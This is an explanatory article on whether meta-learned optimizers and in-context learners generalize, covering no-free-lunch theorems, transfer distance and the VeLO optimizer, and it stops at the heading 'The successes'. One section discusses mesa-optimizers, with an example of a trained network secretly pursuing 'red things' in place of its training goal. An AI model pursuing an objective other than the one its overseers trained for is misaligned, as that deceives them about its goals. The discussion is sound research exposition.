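# Meta-learned optimizers and in-context learning algorithms as tests of learned generality

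## What would make a learned learning procedure general?

In meta-learning, researchers train a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In ordinary machine learning, a person chooses the learning algorithm and the computer uses it to fit a model. For neural networks, the usual choice is gradient descent, which repeatedly measures the error, works out how each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) contributes to it, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Meta-learning leaves part of that choice to training, so the result is a learning procedure, not just a model for one task.

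Gradient descent fits networks to photographs, French sentences and chess positions. A learned procedure meant to replace it needs to work on a similarly wide range of problems, and most do not. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes a trade-off in which the learned procedure needs far less data on a new task, but requires much more data during training and is less general afterwards. Louis Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), makes a similar distinction between few-shot meta-learners, which adapt very quickly to tasks similar to their training tasks, and general-purpose ones, whose learning algorithms carry over to significantly different problems.

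### The two loops

Suppose a network is given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), then the input 4 without its output. The right answer is 12, because the hidden function multiplies by 3. The next sequence comes from another function, perhaps one that multiplies by −0.5, and the network has to infer that function from the new pairs.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) ran this exercise in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* with inputs of 20 numbers instead of one. For each sequence, they drew a random weight vector $w$ and random inputs $x$, and computed each output as $w^\top x$. They had a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, predict each output in the sequence from the pairs that came before it.

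The transformer learns in two loops. In the inner loop, its predictions improve as it reads more pairs within a single sequence. Its weights don't change during this loop, and what it has learned about this particular $w$ is held in its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading. The outer loop, or meta-training, shapes the inner loop through ordinary gradient descent on the weights, here for 500,000 steps with 64 fresh sequences in each. After meta-training, the weights stay fixed and a test runs only the inner loop.

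In the form used by Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, the outer loop minimizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim p(D)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},x_j),\,y_j\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is one task, given as a list of $N$ input-output pairs, and training draws tasks from the meta-training distribution $p(D)$. The network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the first $j-1$ pairs and a new input $x_j$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far its prediction is from the true output $y_j$. The sum runs over the whole sequence, so a network that needs fewer examples has a lower total loss.

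In the regression experiment, the transformer came close to least squares, the best possible method for the problem. Least squares reaches zero error at 20 pairs, where the transformer's normalized squared error was 0.02. At 40 pairs the transformer's error was 0.0006. It could not have done this by recalling weight vectors from training. It had seen 32 million of them, and Garg and colleagues calculated that using the best one would still leave an error of about 0.2.

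The expectation in $J$ covers only tasks drawn from $p(D)$, so the outer loop does not directly optimize how the procedure behaves out of distribution. Many procedures can score well on $p(D)$ and that behavior depends on which one the outer loop finds. This in turn depends on the system's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others.

### What each kind of system receives as its goal

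Most of the evidence on learned generality comes from three kinds of system, which differ in how the inner loop gets its criterion for success.

A learned optimizer is a neural network that trains another neural network. In the version that Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, built, the update rule is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t),\phi)$$

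where $\theta$ now stands for the weights of the network in training, $f$ for its loss, and $\phi$ for the weights of the optimizer. The optimizer receives the loss gradient, the list of directions in which the error rises, and puts out a change for every weight. It is tiny, two recurrent layers of 20 units, because the same small network handles each weight separately with its own memory. The outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to lower the expected loss, summed over the training steps, across a distribution of functions $f$. The number of steps for which the optimizer runs is the unroll length.

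In-context learners of functions, such as the regression transformer, receive labels, which are the correct outputs for earlier inputs. They receive no gradient at test time, so they have to improve their predictions from the labels using whatever method the outer loop has put into their weights. Large language models do something that looks similar when a prompt lists a few French words with their English translations and they translate the next one. Kirsch and many others call such a system a black-box meta-learner because it is a general sequence model with no built-in learning rule.

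In-context reinforcement learners learn from rewards, which are less informative than labels. A reward shows how good the chosen action was but not which action would have been best, so the agent also has to explore. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network (one with memory across steps) on two-armed bandits, which are slot machines with two levers that pay out at unknown rates. At each pull, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward. After 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, they froze the weights and tested the network on new machines. It earned more reward than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but less than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When they removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

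Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) arrived at nearly the same design in *RL²*, with a "slow" reinforcement learning algorithm in the outer loop and a "fast" one in the network's activations. Their agent keeps its memory between episodes of the same task and loses it when the task changes. In a maze with a hidden target, it can therefore search during the first episode and use what it found in later ones.

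These inputs leave different amounts of work to the learned part. Kirsch points out that a learned optimizer is given its main update signal, the gradient, by backpropagation, which humans designed. An in-context learner has to find the direction of improvement itself. So when a learned optimizer works on a new problem, its success is partly due to the gradient.

All three lines of research have older origins. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and should not stop at the first meta-level. Early neural versions mostly used genetic algorithms in the outer loop, which kept them small. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) replaced genetic algorithms with gradient descent. They trained an LSTM-type recurrent network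 with 5,373 weights on 128 random quadratic functions of two variables. At each step the network received a new input and the correct output for the previous one, so it could not simply copy the answer. After training, it could approximate a new quadratic function from about 35 examples. Wang and colleagues used the same set-up with rewards in place of labels. Andrychowicz and colleagues also built on it, changing the architecture so that a learned optimizer could handle networks with tens of thousands of weights.

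### Search that takes any goal

A learning procedure can be general in more than one sense. People who study AI alignment are interested in procedures that pursue whatever goal they receive. John Wentworth calls this general-purpose search in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He defines it as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It need not solve every problem that someone could state, which would be computationally hopeless.

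The most important property in this account is that the process is retargetable, meaning that if only the goal input changes, the process works toward the new goal. A route-finding algorithm such as A*, for example, can find a route between any two points on a map. Retargeting also helps within a single problem, because a planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same process for the subproblem of getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

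Such a process can also drop most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the answer as a guide to the full one, so it doesn't have to generate complete plans and throw out the bad ones. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the exit ignores the walls but hints at which corridor to try. Hints like this tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, which is why Wentworth thinks one process can be both efficient and general. Wentworth also predicts in the same post that training on varied enough problems will favor this kind of process, because one compact general method takes less room in a network than many special ones.

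The older concept of a mesa-optimizer overlaps with this one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition, but a bottle cap that keeps water in is not, because its human designer did the searching. If the training algorithm (the base optimizer) produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, if a network is rewarded for reaching a door and all the doors in its training mazes are red, it might learn to search for red things, and nobody would notice until it was given a maze with doors of another color.

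Wentworth's definition concerns a system's inputs and outputs, while Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure and argue that behavior alone does not settle whether a system is one. Least squares, for example, fits any linear function from its labels, so it is retargetable within that family, but it can do this with a fixed formula, without comparing candidates. A test of transfer is therefore direct evidence about retargetability and only indirect evidence about whether a system is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

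Even so, meta-learned systems are among the most direct tests available of whether training can produce a procedure of this kind. An ordinary image classifier doesn't take a goal as input, and nothing in its training calls for search. Meta-training selects for the learning procedure itself. The goal enters through a known channel, so an experimenter can change it and observe the effect. The procedure's weights stay fixed during the test, so any improvement comes from what the outer loop produced. The meta-training distribution is often defined in a few lines of code, so the experimenter knows what lies outside it. This is much harder to know for a language model trained on a vast body of text. Garg and colleagues studied simple functions partly because it was unclear whether such models learn new tasks from a prompt or look up known ones. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the work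 of Wang's and Duan's groups "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of any machine learning research. They classified learned optimizers separately, as meta-optimization, because optimizing is the task those networks are assigned and not a strategy that emerged because it helped with another task.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes because a narrow set of tasks, a small network or a weak outer loop could cause one. Duan and colleagues ran into a weak outer loop. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, their agent earned 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same architecture matched the Gittins index when they trained it to imitate the index, so the network could implement a better procedure than reinforcement learning had found.

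### Learning is not the same as generalizing

A system that improves as it sees more examples may still be unable to learn anything new. Kirsch and colleagues sort trained systems by how much their predictions improve with more examples of the task at hand and by how well they do on tasks absent from training. Combining these two measurements gives four types, which the multiplication example can illustrate.

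| | Works only on tasks like those in training | Works on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no improvement with examples | Memorization: trained only on "multiply by 3", the network answers 12 to the input 4 before seeing any pair, and still does when the function changes | Zero-shot generalization: the network receives the multiplier in writing and applies one it never met in training, with no examples |
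| Clear improvement with examples | Task identification: trained on ten multipliers, the network uses the first pair to pick one of the ten, and picks wrongly when the true multiplier is an eleventh | General-purpose learning: trained on straight lines, the network also fits a parabola better and better as pairs arrive |

Gradient descent on a suitable loss is the human-made example of general-purpose learning. Kirsch and colleagues report that, as the number of training tasks grows, transformers can progress from memorizing tasks to identifying them, and then to learning more generally.

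Task identification is the main reason results are hard to interpret, because on familiar tasks its learning curve looks just like that of real learning. The objective $J$ does not distinguish them either. Beck and colleagues note that a reinforcement learner facing a known distribution of tasks needs only the current state and the probability of each task given its history to act optimally. A perfect score on $J$ therefore requires only working out which training task is present. When the tasks form a continuum, as with the random vectors $w$, this means estimating 20 numbers from data, which can reasonably be called learning. Task identification becomes clearly distinct from real learning only when the test task lies outside the training distribution.

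### Transfer distance

"Outside the distribution" can mean anything from a slightly noisier regression problem to a different kind of problem altogether. A coarse four-step scale of transfer distance distinguishes these cases. The scale is based on task families. A task family, such as linear functions or mazes with different goals, is a set of tasks that share a structure but differ in their parameters.

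1. *New instance.* The test draws a fresh task from the meta-training distribution, such as a new vector $w$ from the same bell curve. The regression result above belongs here.
2. *Wider parameter range.* The family stays the same and some quantity leaves the range seen in training. Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer on a digit-recognizing network with 20 hidden units and runs of 100 steps. It still beat the hand-designed optimizers with 40 units, and in a separate test with runs of 200 steps.
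3. *New family, same inputs and outputs.* A learner meta-trained on linear functions meets decision trees over the same 20 inputs. Replacing the sigmoid units in the digit network with ReLU units, which respond to their inputs along a differently shaped curve, also fits best here, and at that change the same optimizer stopped working.
4. *New family, different inputs and outputs.* An agent meta-trained on two-armed bandits has to find its way through a maze from camera images.

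The steps are only a ranking, and two tests on the same step can differ a good deal in difficulty. Some cases are a matter of judgment. For example, one could argue that ReLU units are a small change to an otherwise identical network. Much of the reinforcement learning literature cannot reach step 4 because, as Beck and colleagues observe, the tasks usually share their states and actions and differ only in rewards, dynamics and starting points. A black-box agent with two output units cannot choose among five levers.

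For a learned optimizer, it is more useful to define step 4 by the inputs and outputs of the network being trained, so that moving from classifying images to modeling text counts as a step 4 test. The optimizer itself takes in gradients and produces weight changes whatever the network is for, so no test would ever count as step 4 if we went by the optimizer's own inputs and outputs. Because these stay the same in kind, the step is easier for an optimizer than for an in-context learner.

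## What do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out?

The no-free-lunch theorems, proved in the 1990s, show that no learning or search algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. How much they rule out depends on the problems a procedure will actually face. If a learned procedure faced all possible problems equally often, there would be little point in testing it on new task families, because good results on some problems would always be offset by equally bad results on others.

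### Learning from labeled examples

Wolpert (1996) proved the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, which is learning from inputs paired with their correct outputs, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. The theorem concerns error on inputs absent from the training data. The simplest case assumes that there are finitely many possible inputs, the labels contain no noise, an answer is either right or wrong, and every function from inputs to labels is equally likely to be the true one.

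*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose someone has tried six kinds. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it gets both right in one of these four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last, so every algorithm has an average error of 1/2.

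Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a compact general form. Let $Y$ be the set of labels, $X_m$ the inputs in the training data, and $P$ the uniform distribution over functions. Then the expected error of any algorithm $A$ on the remaining inputs is

$$L_A(P,X_m)=\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

which is the error rate of random guessing. The proof needs one observation. If all functions are equally likely, each label for an unseen input still has probability $1/|Y|$ after one has looked at the training labels, so the training data carry no information about anything else.

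The scoring rule matters a little. With squared error, which Garg and colleagues used for their regression transformer, a guess near the middle of the range beats an extreme guess even when the labels are random, but the training data still don't help.

Cross-validation holds back some of the data and keeps whichever algorithm predicts it best, while "anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that predicts it worst. Wolpert's best-known consequence of the theorems is that the two methods do equally well when averaged over all functions. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to produce functions on which anti-cross-validation wins, but the theorem guarantees that there are as many of them as functions on which cross-validation wins, weighted by the size of the win.

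### Searching for a good value

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the version for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. A search algorithm picks a point, observes the function's value there, and uses all its observations so far to pick the next point. The theorem assumes finitely many points and values, again gives all functions equal weight, and counts only evaluations of new points. Without this last condition, an algorithm could do worse than others just by revisiting old points.

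In symbols adapted from Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, for any two algorithms $a$ and $b$,

$$\sum_{f}\delta\big(k,\,c(V(f,m,a))\big)=\sum_{f}\delta\big(k,\,c(V(f,m,b))\big)$$

Here $V(f,m,a)$ is the sequence of values that $a$ finds in its first $m$ evaluations of $f$, and $c$ is any score computed from that sequence. The symbol $\delta$ equals 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which an algorithm gets the score $k$, and the counts are equal for every $k$. So the algorithms have the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average.

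An algorithm searches for a 1 among three points, each with the value 0 or 1. The eight possible functions are 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, where 001 means that only point 3 has a 1. If the algorithm starts with point 3, it finds a 1 on its first try for four functions (001, 011, 101 and 111). Trying point 2 next finds a 1 for two more, and trying point 1 last finds a 1 for one more. The remaining function, 000, has no 1 to find. Every other order gives the same counts of four, two, one and one.

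Wolpert and Macready's proof uses induction on the number of evaluations. Among the functions that agree with the values seen so far, each possible value occurs equally often at any unvisited point the algorithm picks. With $|X|$ points and $|Y|$ values, any given sequence of $m$ values therefore arises from exactly $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions under every algorithm. In the example, $2^{3-1}=4$ functions have the value 1 at the first point tried.

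### A learned procedure is still an algorithm

Now suppose that an outer loop trains a search procedure on only four of the eight functions, the non-decreasing ones: 000, 001, 011 and 111. The best first move is to check point 3, where three of the four have a 1. In the mirrored family, the non-increasing functions 000, 100, 110 and 111, the same first move finds a 1 in only one of the four.

| Functions | Order of points | 1 found at first try | At second | At third | Nothing to find |
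|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | any | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-decreasing | 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-decreasing | 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-increasing | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-increasing | 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A meta-learned search procedure with fixed weights is a rule that uses the points seen so far to choose the next one. The theorem requires nothing more of an algorithm, so it applies whether a person or an outer loop produced the rule. The procedure's gains on the non-decreasing functions are cancelled by its losses on the other four (010, 100, 101 and 110), only one of which has a 1 at point 3.

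The table also shows that two procedures that tie in meta-training can transfer differently, which the theorem does not show. The orders 3-2-1 and 3-1-2 have identical training scores because a non-decreasing function with a 0 at point 3 has no 1 anywhere, so the second move never matters. It does matter on the mirrored family, where 3-1-2 finds a 1 within two tries whenever the function has one, while 3-2-1 needs a third try for the function 100.

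The theorem still applies when the outer loop, which has learned from many tasks what works, is counted as part of the learner. Wolpert's 2020 paper illustrates this with two imaginary professors, Smith and Jones, who each supply a search algorithm for any problem they receive. Smith's algorithms have done better on most past problems. Predicting which professor will win on a new problem is a supervised learning task, with problems as inputs and winners as labels, so the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning applies to it. If all ways of assigning winners to problems are equally likely, Smith's past record is no evidence that Smith will keep winning, even if Jones always supplies random search.

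Wolpert expresses the general relation as an inner product, that is, a sum over functions:

$$\text{performance of } A=\sum_f P(f)\,D_A(f)$$

$P(f)$ is the probability of meeting the problem $f$, and $D_A(f)$ measures how well the algorithm $A$ does on it. Meta-training adjusts $D_A$ to make the sum $\sum_f P(f) D_A(f)$ large for one particular $P$. Testing on another family of problems changes $P$ but not $D_A$.

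Learned optimizers fit this framework less neatly because they receive gradients as well as function values. Roughly speaking, a gradient gives the same information as the values at neighboring points, and Wolpert and Macready already count all the neighbors that a hill-descending algorithm inspects. Under the uniform average over functions, the values at those neighbors carry no information about points further downhill. Gradients are useful because the loss functions people minimize are very different from a typical member of the set of all functions.

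### Closure under permutation

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that all search algorithms perform equally on a collection of equally likely functions if and only if the collection is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives another function in the collection. For example, the set {001, 010, 100} is closed, but the set of non-decreasing functions is not, since it includes 001 but not 010.

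Igel and Toussaint extended the result to functions with unequal probabilities. Let $h_f$ be the histogram of $f$, which counts how many points have each value. All algorithms are then equivalent exactly when

$$h_f=h_g\;\Rightarrow\;p(f)=p(g)$$

for every pair of functions. It is easy to see why the condition is necessary. Suppose that $g$ is a shuffled version of $f$ and less probable. Take one algorithm that visits the points in a fixed order, and another that visits them in the shuffled order, so that it sees on $g$ exactly what the first sees on $f$. A score that rewards only this sequence of values will favor the first algorithm.

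Closed collections are rare. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty collections are closed, and with four points only 31 of 65,535 are. These counts alone are weak evidence about real problems, which don't come from collections picked at random. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on the notion of nearness that most real search spaces have. A collection cannot be closed if neighboring points never differ as sharply as the full range of values would allow, or if no function in it has the largest possible number of local minima. Most problems given to a neural network or an optimizer presumably meet at least one of these conditions.

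If a set of problems isn't closed under permutation, the only guarantee is that some algorithm beats some other on at least one performance measure. This doesn't identify the better algorithm or the size of its advantage, so Igel and Toussaint call it the possibility of a "free appetizer."

### What "unrelated" can mean

People sometimes cite the theorems to argue that a learned procedure cannot work on task families unrelated to its training. Whether this argument holds depends on what "unrelated" means.

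It can mean statistically independent, so that the training tasks provide no evidence about the test tasks. For example, if training used the non-decreasing functions, a coin toss might then decide whether the test functions are non-decreasing or non-increasing. Any first try, including point 3, now succeeds half the time. Under independence, meta-training cannot on average beat the best procedure that someone could have chosen without it. A good procedure may still exist. The order 3-1-2 finds a 1 within two tries if there is one, whichever way the coin lands, and anyone who knew about the coin toss could have written it down beforehand. Transfer is impossible in the full sense only if the value at each point is a separate coin toss, in which case no procedure can learn anything, whether or not it was meta-trained.

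More often, people call two families unrelated when they differ in structure, as linear functions and shallow decision trees do. But in both of these families, nearby inputs usually have similar outputs. A procedure that relies on this regularity can work on both, and the theorems don't rule this out. Most tests at steps 3 and 4 of the transfer-distance scale involve families like these. It is an empirical question whether an outer loop trained on only one family will learn such a procedure or a narrower one that scores equally well in training.

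Finally, someone may build the test family to defeat the procedure, as the mirrored functions defeat the rule "try point 3 first." This is always possible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive from the theorems, without the uniform average, that every algorithm that takes only data does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) describes a program that finds such cases for search by simulating an optimizer on every function and returning one on which the optimizer does worst.

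Any fixed procedure will fail on some functions, but meta-learning may still be able to handle a reversed family. An outer loop trained on both the non-decreasing and the non-increasing functions would favor trying one end and then the other, which works on both. Ordinary tests also aren't designed to defeat the optimizer, even when one trained on photographs is tested on French sentences.

### Do real problems share enough structure?

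The usual reply to the theorems is that the learning problems we face are not uniformly distributed. Giraud-Carrier and Provost made this reply in 2005 and, according to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, distinguished a weak assumption, that the process generating our learning problems is non-uniform, from a strong one, that we know its distribution at least to a useful approximation. Meta-learning looks like a way to get from the weak assumption to the strong one, because its training tasks are samples from that process.

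The weak assumption is very plausible, but by itself it gives little reason to prefer one algorithm over another. Wolpert and Macready had already pointed out that structure justifies a choice of algorithm only if one knows the structure and the algorithm reflects it. If one averages over all possible distributions of problems, instead of over all problems, every algorithm again performs equally well. So the reply needs to say what real problems have in common, and simplicity is the leading candidate.

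The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. A simplicity-weighted prior gives a function $f$ a probability roughly proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$. Lattimore and Hutter prove that under such a prior some algorithm beats random guessing in classification, though they call this result "extremely weak." They get stronger guarantees for an algorithm that always picks the simplest function consistent with the training data, but no computer can run this algorithm exactly, and it needs well-chosen data.

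Their example of badly chosen data resembles the situation of a narrowly trained meta-learner. The inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary strings, and the label is the first digit. If the training data are the first eight strings, 0000 to 0111, every label is 0. The simplest consistent rule is "always 0," which is wrong about all eight remaining strings. If coin tosses decide which strings go into the training data, the algorithm will very likely find the true rule. A preference for simplicity can't make up for training examples that all come from one part of the input space.

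A simplicity-weighted prior helps less with search than with prediction. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a prior breaks the no-free-lunch condition once the search space is large enough. But they also prove that, for any algorithm, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of points. This is because some simple functions are 0 everywhere except at a single point. With a million points, such a function can be described in about 20 bits plus a constant, but finding the special point takes about 500,000 evaluations on average. The constants in these bounds may be tiny, and Everitt and colleagues caution against pessimism. Still, a simple problem can be easy to predict and hard to search, which matters more for in-context reinforcement learners, which have to explore, than for learners that receive labels.

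Wolpert answers Lattimore and Hutter that they have merely assumed a particular prior, which is entirely consistent with the theorems. That is true, and it turns the dispute into a question of fact about real problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, supply some of the facts. They use a trained classifier $p$ as a compression tool for the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ of a dataset:

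$$K(Y\mid X)\le-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)+K(p)+2\log_2K(p)+c$$

Here $K(Y\mid X)$ is the complexity of the labels given the inputs. The sum is the number of bits needed to correct the classifier's predictions, and the next two terms are the bits needed to describe the classifier. If the total is well below the number of bits needed to list the labels, the labels are not random. Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels could be compressed substantially for most of the tabular datasets they tested and for two standard image datasets. They also arranged tabular data, such as airline delay records, into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for vision. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the networks generalized well enough for a complexity-based bound to account for most of their performance.

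This is good evidence that real datasets share structure that one learner can exploit. However, the learner in these experiments was a network trained separately on each dataset with a learning algorithm that people designed. The results suggest that a general learned procedure is possible in principle, but they don't show that an outer loop will learn the shared structure from a narrow set of tasks. Meta-training a transformer on linear functions rewards it for relying on linearity, but not for preferring simple functions more broadly. This is one reason for meta-training on the outputs of random programs.

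Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the demand for a general fact about the world. The theorems treat an algorithm as something that takes only data, whereas many standard methods also take a model, meaning a set of candidate functions that the user chooses to suit the problem. Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. Given a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidates and $n$ independent examples, its expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

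$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal F|}{2n}}$$

whatever the true distribution of the data. The method is justified relative to the model, and the user is responsible for supplying a good one.

This defense suits some meta-learned systems better than others. An in-context learner with fixed weights takes only data, because its assumptions about which functions are likely came from meta-training and nobody can change them at test time. A learned optimizer is closer to a method that takes a model, since the user still chooses the network it trains and the loss it minimizes. But it has no guarantee like the one above, which depends on finding the candidate with the fewest errors. It is uncertain whether a learned optimizer would come close to finding that candidate on an unfamiliar network. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also admit that the line between method and model is much more contentious in deep learning.

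### Baxter's guarantee for tasks from one environment

Theory can guarantee that learning carries over to new tasks, but the guarantee is limited to tasks from the same environment as the training tasks. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) assumes an environment of related tasks. Baxter's *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* gives the example of character recognition, where recognizing each character is a separate task and the same image preprocessing works for all of them. The learner receives examples from several tasks drawn at random from the environment, and looks for a set of candidate functions that contains a good solution to each. Baxter proves that, under certain restrictions, a set that works on enough training tasks will also contain good solutions to new tasks from the same environment.

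Learning tasks together can also save data. In the earlier *Learning Model Bias*, Baxter shows that, in suitable environments, a learner that handles $n$ tasks together needs at most $O(a+b/n)$ examples per task. The tasks share the requirement $b$, so each task's portion of it shrinks as $n$ grows, while $a$ stays the same.

The guarantee works because the training tasks are drawn at random from the same distribution as future tasks, so it doesn't extend to tasks from a different distribution. Liu and Guyon (2021) accept the same restriction in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*. They ask when a system that recommends algorithms can "defeat" the no-free-lunch theorem, and they judge it on new tasks from the same distribution as the old ones.

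A standard inequality shows what happens when the environment changes from $Q$ to $Q'$. If $e$ is a procedure's error on a task, measured between 0 and 1, then

$$\big|\mathbb E_{Q'}[e]-\mathbb E_{Q}[e]\big|\le \mathrm{TV}(Q,Q')$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no task in common. In the three-point example, the non-decreasing and non-increasing families share 000 and 111, so their distance is 1/2. Trying point 3 first fails to find a 1 immediately in a quarter of the cases on the training family and in three quarters on the mirrored one, which is the largest change that the inequality allows. For families that share no tasks the limit is 1, and a procedure that was perfect in training could then have any error at all.

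## How far did the VeLO optimizer carry over to new problems?

If the guarantees for a learned procedure cover only tasks like those it was trained on, one response is to train it on so many kinds of task that most new problems resemble one of them. VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer," is the largest attempt to do this for learned optimizers. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) built it at Google because they wanted one optimizer that could train almost any neural network without tuning.

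Hand-designed optimizers usually need tuning. The most common one, Adam, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set that weight's next step. The user still must choose a learning rate, which scales all the steps, and often finds a good one by repeating the whole training run with different values.

### How VeLO computes an update

A network stores its weights in arrays called tensors, such as the matrix that connects one layer to the next. VeLO runs a separate copy of a 512-unit recurrent network for each tensor. The copies have the same weights but separate memories, and they exchange a little information at each step. Each copy receives summary statistics about its tensor, including the spread of the weights and of their gradient averages over three timescales. It also receives features of the training loss, which are near −1 when the loss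 is falling and near 1 when it is rising.

A much smaller network, with two hidden layers of four units, then computes the update for each weight in the tensor separately. The recurrent network produces the small network's weights by mixing sets of weights from a meta-learned collection, so each tensor gets its own update rule, which can change during training. The small network takes a weight's value and gradient averages as input and outputs a direction and a magnitude for the change. VeLO scales the result by a step size from the recurrent network and by the overall size of the tensor's weights. Because all the weights in a tensor share one rule, a form of symmetry, VeLO can train networks of any size.

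Even with such a tiny network, Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO takes about 46 times as long per weight as plain gradient descent. *PyLO* (Janson, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) later provided faster code for it. In a test training an image classifier with 86 million weights on 32 images at a time, a VeLO update still took 114 milliseconds, compared with 5 for Adam and 56 for computing the loss and gradients. The update takes up a smaller share of training time when each step uses more data or when several chips divide the work.

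VeLO needs one more input from the user, the total number of training steps $T$. At step $t$ it computes

$$\tanh\big(10\,(t/T-s)\big)$$

for nine values of $s$ between 0.03 and 1.1. Each of these numbers rises toward 1 as training passes the fraction $s$ of the run, so together they work like a clock. Meta-training found a use for the clock that nobody had programmed. In small test runs, VeLO's steps grew quickly at the start and shrank near the end, and the loss dropped sharply just before the announced finish. People build similar warm-up and decay schedules into Adam by hand.

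### Four thousand TPU-months of meta-training

Andrychowicz and colleagues had summed the loss over the whole run, but Metz and colleagues used only the training loss at the last step, $L(\phi)=f(\theta_N)$, where $\phi$ is the optimizer's weights and $\theta_N$ is the trained network's weights after $N$ steps. They found that this lowered the final loss, but it doesn't reward steady progress, and the loss sometimes stalls or rises in the middle of a run.

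Finding the gradient of $L$ by backpropagation means tracing the effect of $\phi$ through thousands of updates, and this is often very unstable because a tiny change in $\phi$ can send the whole run down a different path. Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies instead. This method draws a random change $\epsilon$ from a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, trains one network to the end with the optimizer $\phi+\epsilon$ and another with $\phi-\epsilon$, and compares the final losses:

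$$\hat g=\frac{L(\phi+\epsilon)-L(\phi-\epsilon)}{2\sigma^2}\,\epsilon$$

The average of many such estimates is the gradient of a smoothed version of $L$. Losses on different tasks have very different scales, so the team rescaled each task's gradient to length one before averaging. They acknowledge that this leaves meta-training without a well-defined overall objective.

No ready-made collection of training problems existed, so a program generated them. It picked a type of network, a dataset of small images or text, and random values for settings such as width, depth and batch size. The types included simple layered networks, convolutional and residual networks, transformers for text and images, recurrent language models, autoencoders and other learned optimizers. The program then altered many of the tasks to add variety. It rescaled weights by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, lowered the numerical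 precision, or delivered gradients several steps late. In 8% of tasks it replaced the exact gradient with a noisy estimate from evolution strategies.

Every estimate of the meta-gradient required complete training runs, so the tasks had to require little compute. Only a few tasks involved models with as many as 25 million weights. Most of meta-training used runs of 200 to 20,000 steps. The team raised the limit to 200,000 in a last phase after seeing poor results on long runs. Meta-training used up to about 4,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips, for around four weeks.

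VeLO's developers could do only one training run at this scale, and they changed its settings during the run in a way they call "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated." While making these changes, they also watched VeLO's results on part of their later benchmark, so the benchmark is not a completely blind test, although VeLO never trained on its tasks directly.

### The successes

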